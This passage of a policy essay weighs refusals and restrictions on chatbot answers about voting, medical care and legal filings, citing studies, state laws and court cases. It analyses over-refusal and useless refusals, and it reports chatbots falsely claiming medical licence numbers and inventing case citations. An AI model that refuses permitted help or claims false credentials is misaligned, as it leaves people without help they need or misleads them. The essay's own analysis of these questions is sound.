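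Voluntary limits also tend to be uneven. *(S)elected Moderation*, a 2024 audit by the nonprofit AI Forensics, found that Microsoft's Copilot blocked election questions much more reliably in English than in German. In Brazil in March, Meta AI could refuse a question about the best candidate while Gemini answered it with a ranked list. A voter who meets a refusal can try another chatbot, so one company's restraint may achieve little. Brazil's legal rule did not solve this in its first two months, although it applied to all chatbots. In May the scores ranged from 36% to 100%.

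### Refusing, or sending voters to an official source

If a chatbot often gets voting rules wrong, a developer might prefer that it didn't answer. Whether this helps depends on what voters do next. Let w be the share of answers that are wrong, and f the share of refused voters who then find the correct answer elsewhere. Suppose, for simplicity, that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and that a voter who finds nothing is neither better nor worse off. Refusing is then better when

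f > 1 − 2w

The error rates that Lopes reports from the Eko study allow a rough estimate, although Eko's questions went well beyond procedure. At Gemini's 8% error rate, refusal is worthwhile only if more than 84% of refused voters find the right answer elsewhere. That threshold falls to 76% at the 12% rate for ChatGPT and Grok, and to 52% at Meta AI's 24%. Barring answers to procedural questions might therefore make sense for a very unreliable chatbot but be a mistake for a better one.

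The assumption about harm is debatable. If a wrong answer does three times as much harm as a right one does good, the figure at a 12% error rate falls from 76% to 52%. That ratio might be realistic for a registration deadline, since a misinformed voter can't undo missing it. It is probably too high for a polling station's opening hours, since most people could come back later.

A developer can also raise f by choosing what the refusal contains. Meta AI's block in March was about the least useful kind. When asked who was running for president, it replied that it couldn't find specific information about candidates for that year, and none of its answers cited an official source. Voters learned nothing from it and weren't told where else to look. A refusal with a link to the electoral court's list of candidates would have prevented a recommendation just as well, and following the link would have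 taken a few seconds.

This kind of referral became more common in Brazil. ITS Rio found official sources in about 30% of answers in May, up from 12% in March. Gemini's share rose from 8% to 58%. Its referrals usually came at the end of an answer and advised users to check the electoral court's website. Some of the increase may come from a looser definition, because the March report counted only clickable links and Gemini's referrals in May had no links. Gemini also kept ranking candidates in the same answers. A referral after a ranked list is better than nothing, but a voter who already has a candidate's name may not follow it.

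For procedural questions, a good default is for the chatbot to answer from the official page and link to it. The voter gets the information straight away and can check it if the stakes are high. If the chatbot can't find a current official page, it should say so and give the election authority's address instead of guessing. A link won't correct an error for a voter who never opens it, so the developer still has to reduce the error rate.

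Referrals work differently when a voter asks who the best candidate is, because no official source can answer that. Refusing to choose doesn't seem to me to favour any party or deprive voters, as long as the chatbot still offers the facts. It can list all the candidates in random order, set out what each proposes on the voter's chosen issue, and link to their registered programmes.

Withholding those facts as well would hurt some voters more than others. When a chatbot refuses to compare two health plans, someone who follows politics closely loses little, but a first-time voter, or one who struggles with long official documents, may lose the only comparison they would have read. Theo Araujo of the Amsterdam School of Communication Research told AFP that one in ten people in a study of the 2025 Dutch elections were likely to use chatbots to look up candidates, and that voters tend to assume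 the answers are neutral. That trust is a good reason to stop chatbots from favouring candidates, but it also means that a careful, sourced answer could help people whom the official website doesn't reach.

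## Should medical advice from models be barred, or passed through clinicians?

Voters whom a chatbot turns away can look up the rules on an official website, but patients need a clinician to examine something like a rash, and may have to wait for one or be unable to pay. American states have responded very differently. Illinois bars AI from providing therapy, Pennsylvania has sued a company over chatbots that claimed to be doctors, and Utah lets AI systems issue prescriptions while physicians gradually check fewer of them. The research so far gives little support for barring medical answers in general, and suggests that a clinician's approval may protect patients less than one would expect.

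### What Illinois forbids

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 2025, covers therapy and psychotherapy, which it defines as services to diagnose, treat or improve a person's mental or behavioural health. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer these services to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts them. Licensed professionals may use AI, but may not allow it to:

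- make independent therapeutic decisions;
- communicate therapeutically with clients;
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional hasn't reviewed and approved;
- detect emotions or mental states.

The Act bars AI from holding therapeutic conversations with clients and allows it to draft treatment plans only if a professional reviews them. Professionals can still use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping therapy notes and finding referrals. If they record or transcribe a session for the AI to work on, they must first notify the client in writing and get the client's agreement. Clicking "accept" on general terms of use doesn't count as agreement.

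The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can investigate suspected violations and, after a hearing, impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Act doesn't specify whether counseling a thousand people through a chatbot counts as one violation or a thousand, which would matter a lot to a large company.

The Act is clearest about products sold as therapy, and much less clear about a general chatbot that comforts someone after a bereavement. That conversation could count as a service to improve mental health. But the Act exempts self-help materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy, and a general chatbot might fit that description. If it does, the law oddly lets clients confide in a general chatbot that nobody supervises, but bars their therapist from letting a chatbot counsel them between sessions, even if the therapist reads every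 message.

A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited exemption for genuine clinical research. That seems wise, because without trials it is hard to tell whether the ban protects patients or deprives them of something useful.

Other states have passed similar laws. *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026) listed Illinois, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont in August. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed the same six in November and added Nevada. The total may well rise, since the *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts almost 126 chatbot bills in 37 states this year, although many concern other subjects.

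The California bill, SB 903, is closer to requiring clinician review than to a ban. It would stop AI tools from making therapy-related decisions unless a licensed professional assesses them, and companies from marketing chatbots as therapists. In August it was before the state assembly's fiscal committee.

### Chatbots that claim a medical licence

Pennsylvania has targeted false claims that medical advice comes from a doctor. In February 2026, a task force in its Department of State began looking for chatbots posing as licensed professionals. In May, the state sued Character.AI, a site where users talk to invented characters. White (2026) reports in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that false licence numbers are a key part of the state's argument.

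The news organisation Spotlight PA then tried something similar on other popular companion and role-playing chatbots. A reporter chose a ready-made doctor character, or wrote a description to create one, then listed symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Bots on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number when asked.

Barring models from producing fake medical licence numbers would cause few false refusals, because few people have a legitimate need for one. The bar should also be fairly easy to enforce, because a claim to hold a licence is much easier to recognise in text than tailored advice. OpenAI's usage policy already forbids such claims. A role-playing site could object that its users know the doctor is fictional, especially when they wrote the character themselves, but the only ordinary use of a licence number is to confirm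 that a doctor is real.

A rule against chatbots posing as medical professionals removes only one reason for trusting a bad answer. It still allows a chatbot that doesn't claim to be a doctor to tell someone with a dangerous headache to lie down, and that advice does the same harm with or without the claim.

### Utah's staged gate

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive particular rules for a company. State and federal laws technically don't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The first pilot began in January 2026, when the company Doctronic started using AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. By October, Legion, Nolla and August AI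 also had pilots, and two health systems had signed on, according to Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026).

Nolla Health's pilot, announced on 5 October, goes further than Doctronic's because its AI starts a treatment instead of continuing one that a doctor chose. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), an adult verifies their identity, fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles. In 10 to 15 minutes the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the app offers only creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and refers severe or complex cases to a human doctor.

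Both companies start with full review and loosen it in stages:

| Stage | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (new acne prescriptions) |
|---|---|---|
| One | A physician approves every renewal before the pharmacy receives it (first 250 patients) | Two physicians independently approve every prescription (first 100 patients) |
| Two | A physician reviews renewals soon after the AI issues them (next 1,000 patients) | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly (up to 500 patients) |
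| Three | Physicians check a random sample | A physician checks 10% each month, plus every escalation or side effect |

The Doctronic patient numbers come from Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The company may plan to check fewer cases than the table suggests, since Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic would check only 10% in the second phase.

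To advance, Nolla needs written approval from the state and must meet safety targets that include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Stage one must last at least four weeks and stage two at least eight, so sampling can't begin before late December.

These targets can expose a common problem but not a rare one. If nothing goes seriously wrong among n patients, one can be 95% confident only that the true rate of serious harm is below roughly 3/n. That limit is 3% for 100 patients and 0.6% for 500. These limits seem acceptable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but they would be a poor basis for letting an AI start patients on blood thinners.

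This matters because pilots tend to expand. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of health policy and law, on the risk of "scope creep", in which a vendor changes an accepted tool without the same scrutiny as before. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs, including some for diabetes, once the state considers the system safe.

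Mello also found Doctronic's contract unclear about who is accountable if the AI injures a patient. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against the company as long as it keeps to the contract. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's later contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), is clearer. It bars Nolla from disclaiming liability in its terms of service for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output, and an injured patient can still sue under any law the state hasn't waived. Developers' usage policies, by contrast, tend to place liability on the user.

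Doctors have been wary of Utah's Doctronic pilot. The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of it only after it had started, and 11 of the board's 14 members asked in April for its immediate suspension. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That is a good reply for the first phase, but it won't apply in the third, when physicians will no longer review every renewal. In June the American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and physician oversight.

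### Can a chatbot help people with their symptoms?

Illinois and Utah made their rules before anyone had much evidence on what happens when ordinary people ask a chatbot about their health. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations at home, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, with the second answer given on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

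The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group, whose members could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge.

| How often a relevant condition came up | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
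| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less | 34.5% or less |

The models could give the right answers, but participants often did not end up with them. One reason was that participants left out necessary information, as they did in the first message of 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely. Participants also often failed to pick out the right suggestion from several wrong ones. The models' advice was inconsistent too. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

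The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, and only about 43% of all answers on that question were right. The models working alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, so perfect communication between users and chatbots wouldn't have solved the problem.

The study is strong but somewhat dated, because developers have since replaced all three models. Participants were also imagining someone else's illness, and a person with real chest pain may describe it better. But more medical knowledge alone wouldn't fix the main failure, since these models already had enough. A newer model would have to get better at asking questions and at making the important answer hard to miss.

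Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested the first of these. They built symptom-checking chatbots on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and studied them in the Fitbit app with 13,917 people who described their real symptoms. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One was instructed only to stick to health topics and otherwise let the user lead, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and one of them also gave provisional lists during the interview. On average, the interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate than the user-led one.

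The team then gave clinicians the conversation transcripts of 517 participants who had reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider. The clinicians and SymptomAI each listed up to five possible diagnoses, and another clinician judged the lists without knowing who had written them. When only one of the two lists contained the right diagnosis, it was SymptomAI's about two and a half times as often as the clinician's.

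This result reflects less badly on doctors than it seems to, because the clinicians in the study could only read, while a doctor in a surgery can examine the patient, ask a follow-up question or order a blood test. The study also treated as correct whatever diagnosis participants reported having been told. It scored the chatbot's list, not what people understood or did afterwards, so users might still overlook the right suggestion, as they did in the British experiment. The study does show that how a chatbot conducts the conversation makes a large difference, and neither a bar nor a topic restriction improves that.

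### Vanishing disclaimers

A less restrictive option than barring medical advice or passing it through clinicians is to have the model warn people that it isn't a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, found that models had largely stopped doing this. In early 2025 they put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 models and 0.97% for 2025 models.

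The 2022 baseline is shaky because it rests on one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The definition of a disclaimer was also narrow, as it included statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" but not recommendations to consult a doctor. Models may therefore have stopped stating their limits while still recommending a doctor, which is probably the more useful advice. The researchers also used the developers' programming interfaces, so they didn't test any warnings that the consumer apps display around the answer.

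The study reports a similar fall in disclaimers for medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025, but the second figure doesn't fit its other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of four models from 2025, gave a disclaimer for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin photographs. A simple average across the four models would be about 10%.

Disclaimers were never closely matched to risk. In 2022 GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but to only 0.3% of its answers about drug safety and interactions, where a mistake can poison someone. Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer on every medical answer, adapted to how serious the case is. They didn't test whether disclaimers change what people do, and a warning that appears on every answer is easy to ignore. A specific instruction, such as "call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm",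 seems more likely to help.

Developers have meanwhile been relaxing their chatbots' limits on discussing health, as Anthropic did when it loosened Claude Fable 5's biology classifiers in August. The most capable general models are therefore becoming easier to consult without a clinician, even as some states bar AI from parts of medicine.

### Does a clinician's review catch mistakes?

Utah's pilots and the developers' usage policies both rely on a professional to catch the model's errors. In the first five months of the Doctronic pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, and in the other 9% they wanted more information, such as a lab result. They thought 31% of the AI's escalations were overly cautious.

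So the physicians were evidently not approving everything automatically. The law firm Hooper Lundy says the disagreements between the AI and the physicians posed anywhere from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk to patients. But the sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review.

The published results also include a higher agreement rate of 97%, which counts second reviews. When the first physician didn't approve a renewal, a second reviewed it and sided with the AI about two-thirds of the time. Since only unapproved renewals got a second review, this step could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second review of the approved renewals might have found some that the first physician should have stopped. The physicians' disagreement also suggests that many of the unapproved cases had no single right answer.

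Agreement is a poor target for the same reason. A physician who approves every prescription without reading it will agree with the AI 100% of the time, which meets Nolla's 95% requirement. The state could test the reviewers by adding invented cases with known mistakes to the queue, such as a renewal for a patient who has just reported a dangerous side effect, and counting how many they catch. It should repeat the test as the workload grows, because people become less careful when almost everything they check is fine.

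Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a correct answer. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with AI assistance read chest X-rays no better than those without it, and both did worse than the AI alone. In another, physicians with a language model diagnosed only slightly better than physicians without one, and the model alone did best. These doctors used AI as an aid rather than approving its decisions, but both tasks require knowing when to trust it.

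The two kinds of reviewing mistake can be combined in a simple formula. Let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and r the share of its correct answers that the reviewer changes to wrong ones. The error rate after review is then

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)r

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers.

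| Model's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 3.9% |
| 2% | 2.8% |

The same reviewer halves a bad model's errors, barely reduces a good model's and slightly increases an excellent model's. But some errors can do much more harm than others. Asking for an unnecessary blood test delays a prescription renewal by a few days, while missing a drug interaction could kill someone, so review can be worthwhile even when it increases the total number of errors. Still, a review requirement that made sense for one model may need to be reconsidered for the next.

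The information a reviewer sees probably matters more than how carefully they review it. Doctronic's physicians judged renewals on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient never mentioned a symptom, as often happened in the British study, it won't be in the record the physician approves. In the Fitbit study, clinicians and SymptomAI did about equally well when the clinicians felt confident in their diagnoses, but the clinicians did worse when they were unsure. Having a clinician reread a transcript may therefore help least in the cases that most need a second opinion.

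A reviewer can judge a model's advice much better with the patient's full history. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considers whether Doctronic's prescription renewals should require access to the patient's health record from an ordinary clinic. It weighs the benefits of this requirement against the information clinicians routinely have when they renew prescriptions. The comparison is fair because a busy doctor may also renew a prescription without checking much.

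### Patients nobody examines and patients nobody treats

Supporters of a bar worry that chatbots advise people they can't see. A model can't feel an abdomen or notice that a patient is confused, and it may persuade someone who should be in hospital to stay at home. There is some evidence that people look up symptoms instead of visiting the doctor. Breda and colleagues cite research in which a rise in searches for a symptom predicted a fall in outpatient visits for it, although some of the missed visits may have been unnecessary. Participants in the British study also tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was, but so did the control group, which suggests that the chatbots weren't the cause.

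That control group approximates what patients would do under a bar, just as the value of refusing election questions depended on what voters did after being refused. People without an assigned chatbot chose the right action about as often as those with one. A bar on the models of 2024 would therefore have done people like the participants little good or harm, apart from annoying them. A bar on today's models could easily harm patients more if newer chatbots are better at interviewing them.

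The participants had search engines and could choose to see a doctor under a health service that doesn't charge for visits. People with fewer alternatives would lose more from a restriction. Robert Boykin of TechNet, a technology trade group, objected to California's bill because every county in the state is short of behavioural healthcare workers, and the bill would put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools. TechNet's members would profit from fewer restrictions, but the shortage is a real problem for any rule that requires clinicians to review a model's advice. Where there are too few clinicians, such a rule blocks access to the advice, just as requiring a lawyer's review does for a tenant who has no lawyer.

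The argument for a bar is strongest for therapy, but these trials are least informative there because they tested symptoms and diagnoses, not months of conversation with someone in distress. So reports a wave of lawsuits alleging that chatbots worsened users' mental health, in some cases leading to suicide, and a warning from the American Psychological Association that AI isn't equipped to deal with suicidal thoughts. People who turn to a chatbot in a crisis may be the least able to notice bad advice. They may also have chosen it because it was free and available at night, when no therapist was. A legislature that bars chatbots from this role should therefore make sure that crisis lines are staffed.

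The case for requiring clinician review is much stronger for prescriptions than for advice. An AI's decision to prescribe has no effect until a pharmacist supplies the drug, so it can be checked before then. In the Doctronic pilot, patients and pharmacists can also ask for a human physician at any time. Advice about whether a cough needs a doctor has no such checkpoint. The patient usually acts on it within minutes, so a clinician who reviewed the conversation the following week would usually be too late to change what the patient did.

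## Can courts keep unreliable AI text out of legal filings?

Other people handle a court filing before it takes effect, as they do a prescription, so they have a chance to check it. Courts can also punish whoever signed it. These safeguards work best against invented cases, because anyone can search a database to see whether a case exists. They work less well when a filing misdescribes a real case, because somebody has to read the case to notice.

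### From the signature to the sanction

*Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, made the problem famous. The passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and filed a brief citing at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the decisions, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and handed in copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin, records that Castel was punishing the lawyers for refusing to admit the mistake as well as for making it.

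The first check on a filing is the signature. Under Rule 11 of the American federal rules, anyone who signs a filing, including a person without a lawyer, certifies that after a reasonable inquiry they believe their claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", and Hicks (2026) points out in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that appeals courts now quote that line to lawyers.

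Some signers skip the check because they are short of time, and others trust the tool too much. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a lawyer for the insurer State Farm whose firm admitted citing nonexistent authorities across eight filings. She had believed that her legal AI platform was connected to Westlaw, a commercial legal database, and that it checked its own citations. *Hallucination-Free?* (2025) found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which do search such databases, gave false information in 17% to 33% of tests, although newer versions may do better.

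If the signer doesn't check a filing, the opponent has the strongest motive to do so. But much debt-collection litigation is meant to be won by default, according to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, and when the opponent never responds, nobody on the other side reads the citations.

Clerks and judges are the remaining check on fake citations. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) cites several rulings in which judges complain that courts are badly placed to check citations. Judges' own documents have also contained fake citations, according to *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

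Judges who find fabricated material in a filing can choose from a wide range of sanctions. One federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, as Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports. A court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a man who had no lawyer and ordered him to pay the other side's fees and costs. Dismissal could be far worse than a fine for someone trying to keep a home.

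### Rules written for AI, and courts that did without them

Some courts have added rules to make people who sign filings take checking them more seriously. In 2026 the Florida Supreme Court began requiring filers to certify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The rule applies however the filer produced the citations.

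A bill before the California legislature in August 2026 would require people to disclose generative AI use to the court for every document they submit, ComplexDiscovery reports. It would also bar anyone from delegating the practice of law to generative AI.

In 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed a rule requiring filers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI or that a person had checked the result. It dropped the idea in June 2024, reminding lawyers that they were already responsible for the accuracy of their filings and that using AI would be no excuse. Fake citations kept coming, and the court has since cited Charlotin's database in an opinion. But courts with special AI rules have kept receiving fake citations too, so this doesn't show that the Fifth Circuit chose badly.

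A case from Nebraska supports the Fifth Circuit's approach. In *State v. Smith*, decided on 4 December 2026, the state's supreme court found two fictitious cases cited in a criminal appeal. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked them properly. She couldn't explain where they came from, and denied using generative AI to write that part of the brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that the court never determined the cause. It didn't need to, because lawyers must verify their citations whether or not they use AI. The court removed the citations and the arguments that relied on them, and referred the lawyer for possible discipline. Under a disclosure rule, the judges would have had to decide whether her denial was true.

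English courts have also relied mainly on existing duties. In June 2025 the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite fake cases could face contempt proceedings or, in the worst cases, referral to the police. Even so, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews and asked it for a "tear-jerking" victim statement that would secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal condemned this use of AI, which checking citations would not have revealed.

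### What the database counts

Charlotin started the database in April 2025 and finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. The database normally includes a case only if the court found or implied in a ruling that a party relied on material invented by AI, not if an opponent merely alleged it. Charlotin makes some exceptions for decisions that left the use of AI unconfirmed.

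*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had 2,334 cases by late November 2026. Most involve people representing themselves. Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800, very roughly four in ten. According to the software vendor Vaquill, the United States accounted for 1,492 of the 2,184 cases listed on 10 October. This probably overstates the American share, because American court records are easier to search than most. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British tracker, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 in October.

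New cases have fallen this year, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth quarter had 117 by late November, but that figure will rise. The database grew by 150 between 10 October and late November, so if both November figures date from the same day, at least 33 of the additions were decisions from before October. Judges also rule on filings weeks or months after receiving them, so a fall in decisions reflects earlier filings.

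### Have sanctions helped?

For more than two years after *Mata*, the number of cases kept growing despite publicity and fines. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports that an earlier version of the database had 712 decisions, about 90% of them from 2025. Riana Pfefferkorn observes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that the problem persisted despite judges' standing orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses. Many more people were using AI by then, so sanctions may still have prevented some fakes.

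Charlotin credits the 2026 decline mainly to better models and tools, but tests by Liu and colleagues found uneven progress through late 2025. They gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight versions of ChatGPT that had each been the free default, and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% in early versions to 1.23% in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Models released since then may well have improved.

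Liu and colleagues found that self-represented people's share of the fakes has risen every year. This weakly suggests that sanctions work, since lawyers, who can lose their licences, may have become more careful. But the share would also rise if more people without lawyers had started using AI.

The larger problem is that nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. The number of decisions in the database depends on four things:

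decisions = filings × share written with AI × share of those containing a fake × share of fakes that a judge notices and writes about

The number on the left fell by 19% between the first and third quarters. If AI-assisted filings grew by half over the same period, the product of the other two factors must have fallen by about 46%, which would be a big improvement if it came from fewer fakes. But if AI use stayed the same and judges became a fifth less likely to write about fakes because they were now routine, there was no improvement.

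Estimates of the share of complaints written with AI vary widely. For *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) ran a detector on 1,600 federal complaints from 2019 to 2026 and found AI text in 18% of those from early 2026. Stanford researchers found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints they examined from Santa Clara County, California. They also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The share of AI-written complaints also isn't a good guide to the share of AI-written briefs, where most citations appear, because a complaint mostly tells the plaintiff's story and may cite few cases.

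### A ban, a disclosure rule or a citation check

Courts and legislators have three main options beyond the ordinary duty to verify: ban AI drafting, require people to disclose it, or check citations automatically. Each option would catch different errors.

| Error | Ban on AI drafting | Disclosure rule | Automatic citation check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case that doesn't exist | Prevents it if the filer obeys | Prompts someone to look | Finds most |
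| A real case, misquoted or misdescribed | Prevents those caused by AI | Prompts a closer reading | The best models find most, with many false alarms |
| A real case that a later court overturned | Prevents those caused by AI | Prompts someone to look | Needs a citator, a service that tracks later rulings |
| An argument that hurts the filer's own side | Prevents AI's bad arguments and its good ones | Little use to the filer | Misses it |
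| An AI-written witness statement | Prevents it if the filer obeys | Reveals it if the filer is honest | Misses it |
| A citation mistake by a person | No effect | No effect | Often finds it |

A ban on AI text in legal filings is very hard to enforce, even though it looks like the strongest option. Detectors are too unreliable to justify punishing anyone, so a court would mostly catch people whose AI had invented something, whom it can already punish. The ban would also stop careful people from using a tool that helps them.

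A disclosure rule also depends on honesty, and it becomes less informative as AI use spreads. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of law students working as summer associates at firms said they used AI on the job. If nearly every filing carries the same notice, a clerk can't use it to decide which ones to check. Disclosure makes more sense for evidence, where a judge needs to know whether a statement is in the witness's own words.

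An automatic check works regardless of who wrote the text. The simplest version looks up whether each case exists. The Free Law Project, an American nonprofit, runs a free service that matches citations against more than 18 million on record. Finding the subtler errors requires software that reads the cited case. Liu and colleagues collected 1,300 excerpts, mostly from real appeal briefs, inserted errors into many of them, and tested such software on 390. With search tools, GPT-5 found 84.4% of all the errors, including 83.2% of the misdescribed cases and 95.2% of the altered quotations, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, because free databases often lack the official page numbering. The software also found more than ten mistakes that lawyers had made before chatbots existed.

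Only 40.8% of GPT-5's flags were correct. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the share was 76.1%, but it found only 62.8% of the errors. The share of correct flags would probably be lower for both on real filings, where bad citations are likely rarer than in the full collection, in which about a quarter were bad. If only 10 in 1,000 citations were bad and Claude Code made mistakes at the same rates, it would catch about six of them and wrongly flag about 60 good ones.

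These false alarms matter less than a chatbot classifier's false refusals, because a person can settle each one by looking up the case. They would matter a great deal if the court rejected filings automatically, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged as fake 65.9% of the test's 132 genuine citations that the free database didn't list. A court's filing system could instead show the flags to the filer before accepting the document, so that the filer could fix an invented case before it became grounds for a sanction.

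Even a perfect citation check would leave false law in filings. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who removed the quotation marks around invented quotes in a brief but left the false legal claims in place. Research that Hicks cites found that even strong models sometimes concede points the client didn't need to give up. Only someone who understands the case can catch that, and a person without a lawyer may not have anyone who does.

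### When does software practise law?

Courts check filings after someone has written them. The rules against practising law without a licence could apply earlier, by making it unlawful for a chatbot to give legal advice or draft the document.

These rules are newer than American courts. Kalish (2026) recounts in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* that an 1842 New Hampshire law let any citizen over 21 practise law. Illinois was stricter. In 1841 its supreme court refused a brief signed by a litigant's unlicensed agent, saying that the licensing law protected people from the "unskillfulness of pretenders". A 1917 Illinois law, passed after companies had begun to compete with lawyers for office work, bars corporations from providing legal services.

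Books and software have mostly escaped these rules. In 1967 a non-lawyer was convicted over a best-selling guide to estate planning, but the conviction was overturned on free speech grounds, Bloomberg Government reports. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, a website that sells legal documents, wasn't practising law, because it filled in forms with information that customers supplied.

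A chatbot is harder to excuse on those grounds. A book gives every reader the same text, and a form leaves the customer to decide what to claim. A chatbot can take a tenant's account, choose a defence and write the argument, which is much closer to what a lawyer does. More than half of the chatbot answers that Escher and colleagues tested contained legal advice, so applying the rules strictly would affect much of what people already use chatbots for. The developers' terms don't settle this, because a court decides what counts as practising law.

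### DoNotPay and the suit against OpenAI

The best-known American action against an AI legal service concerned its advertising, not whether it needed a license to practice law. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer. The FTC's final order, from February 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from claiming, without evidence, that its service could replace a professional.

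DoNotPay could therefore keep selling legal help as long as it stopped exaggerating. This kind of order works against a company that advertises a robot lawyer, but it does little about a general chatbot that gives the same advice without claiming to be a lawyer.

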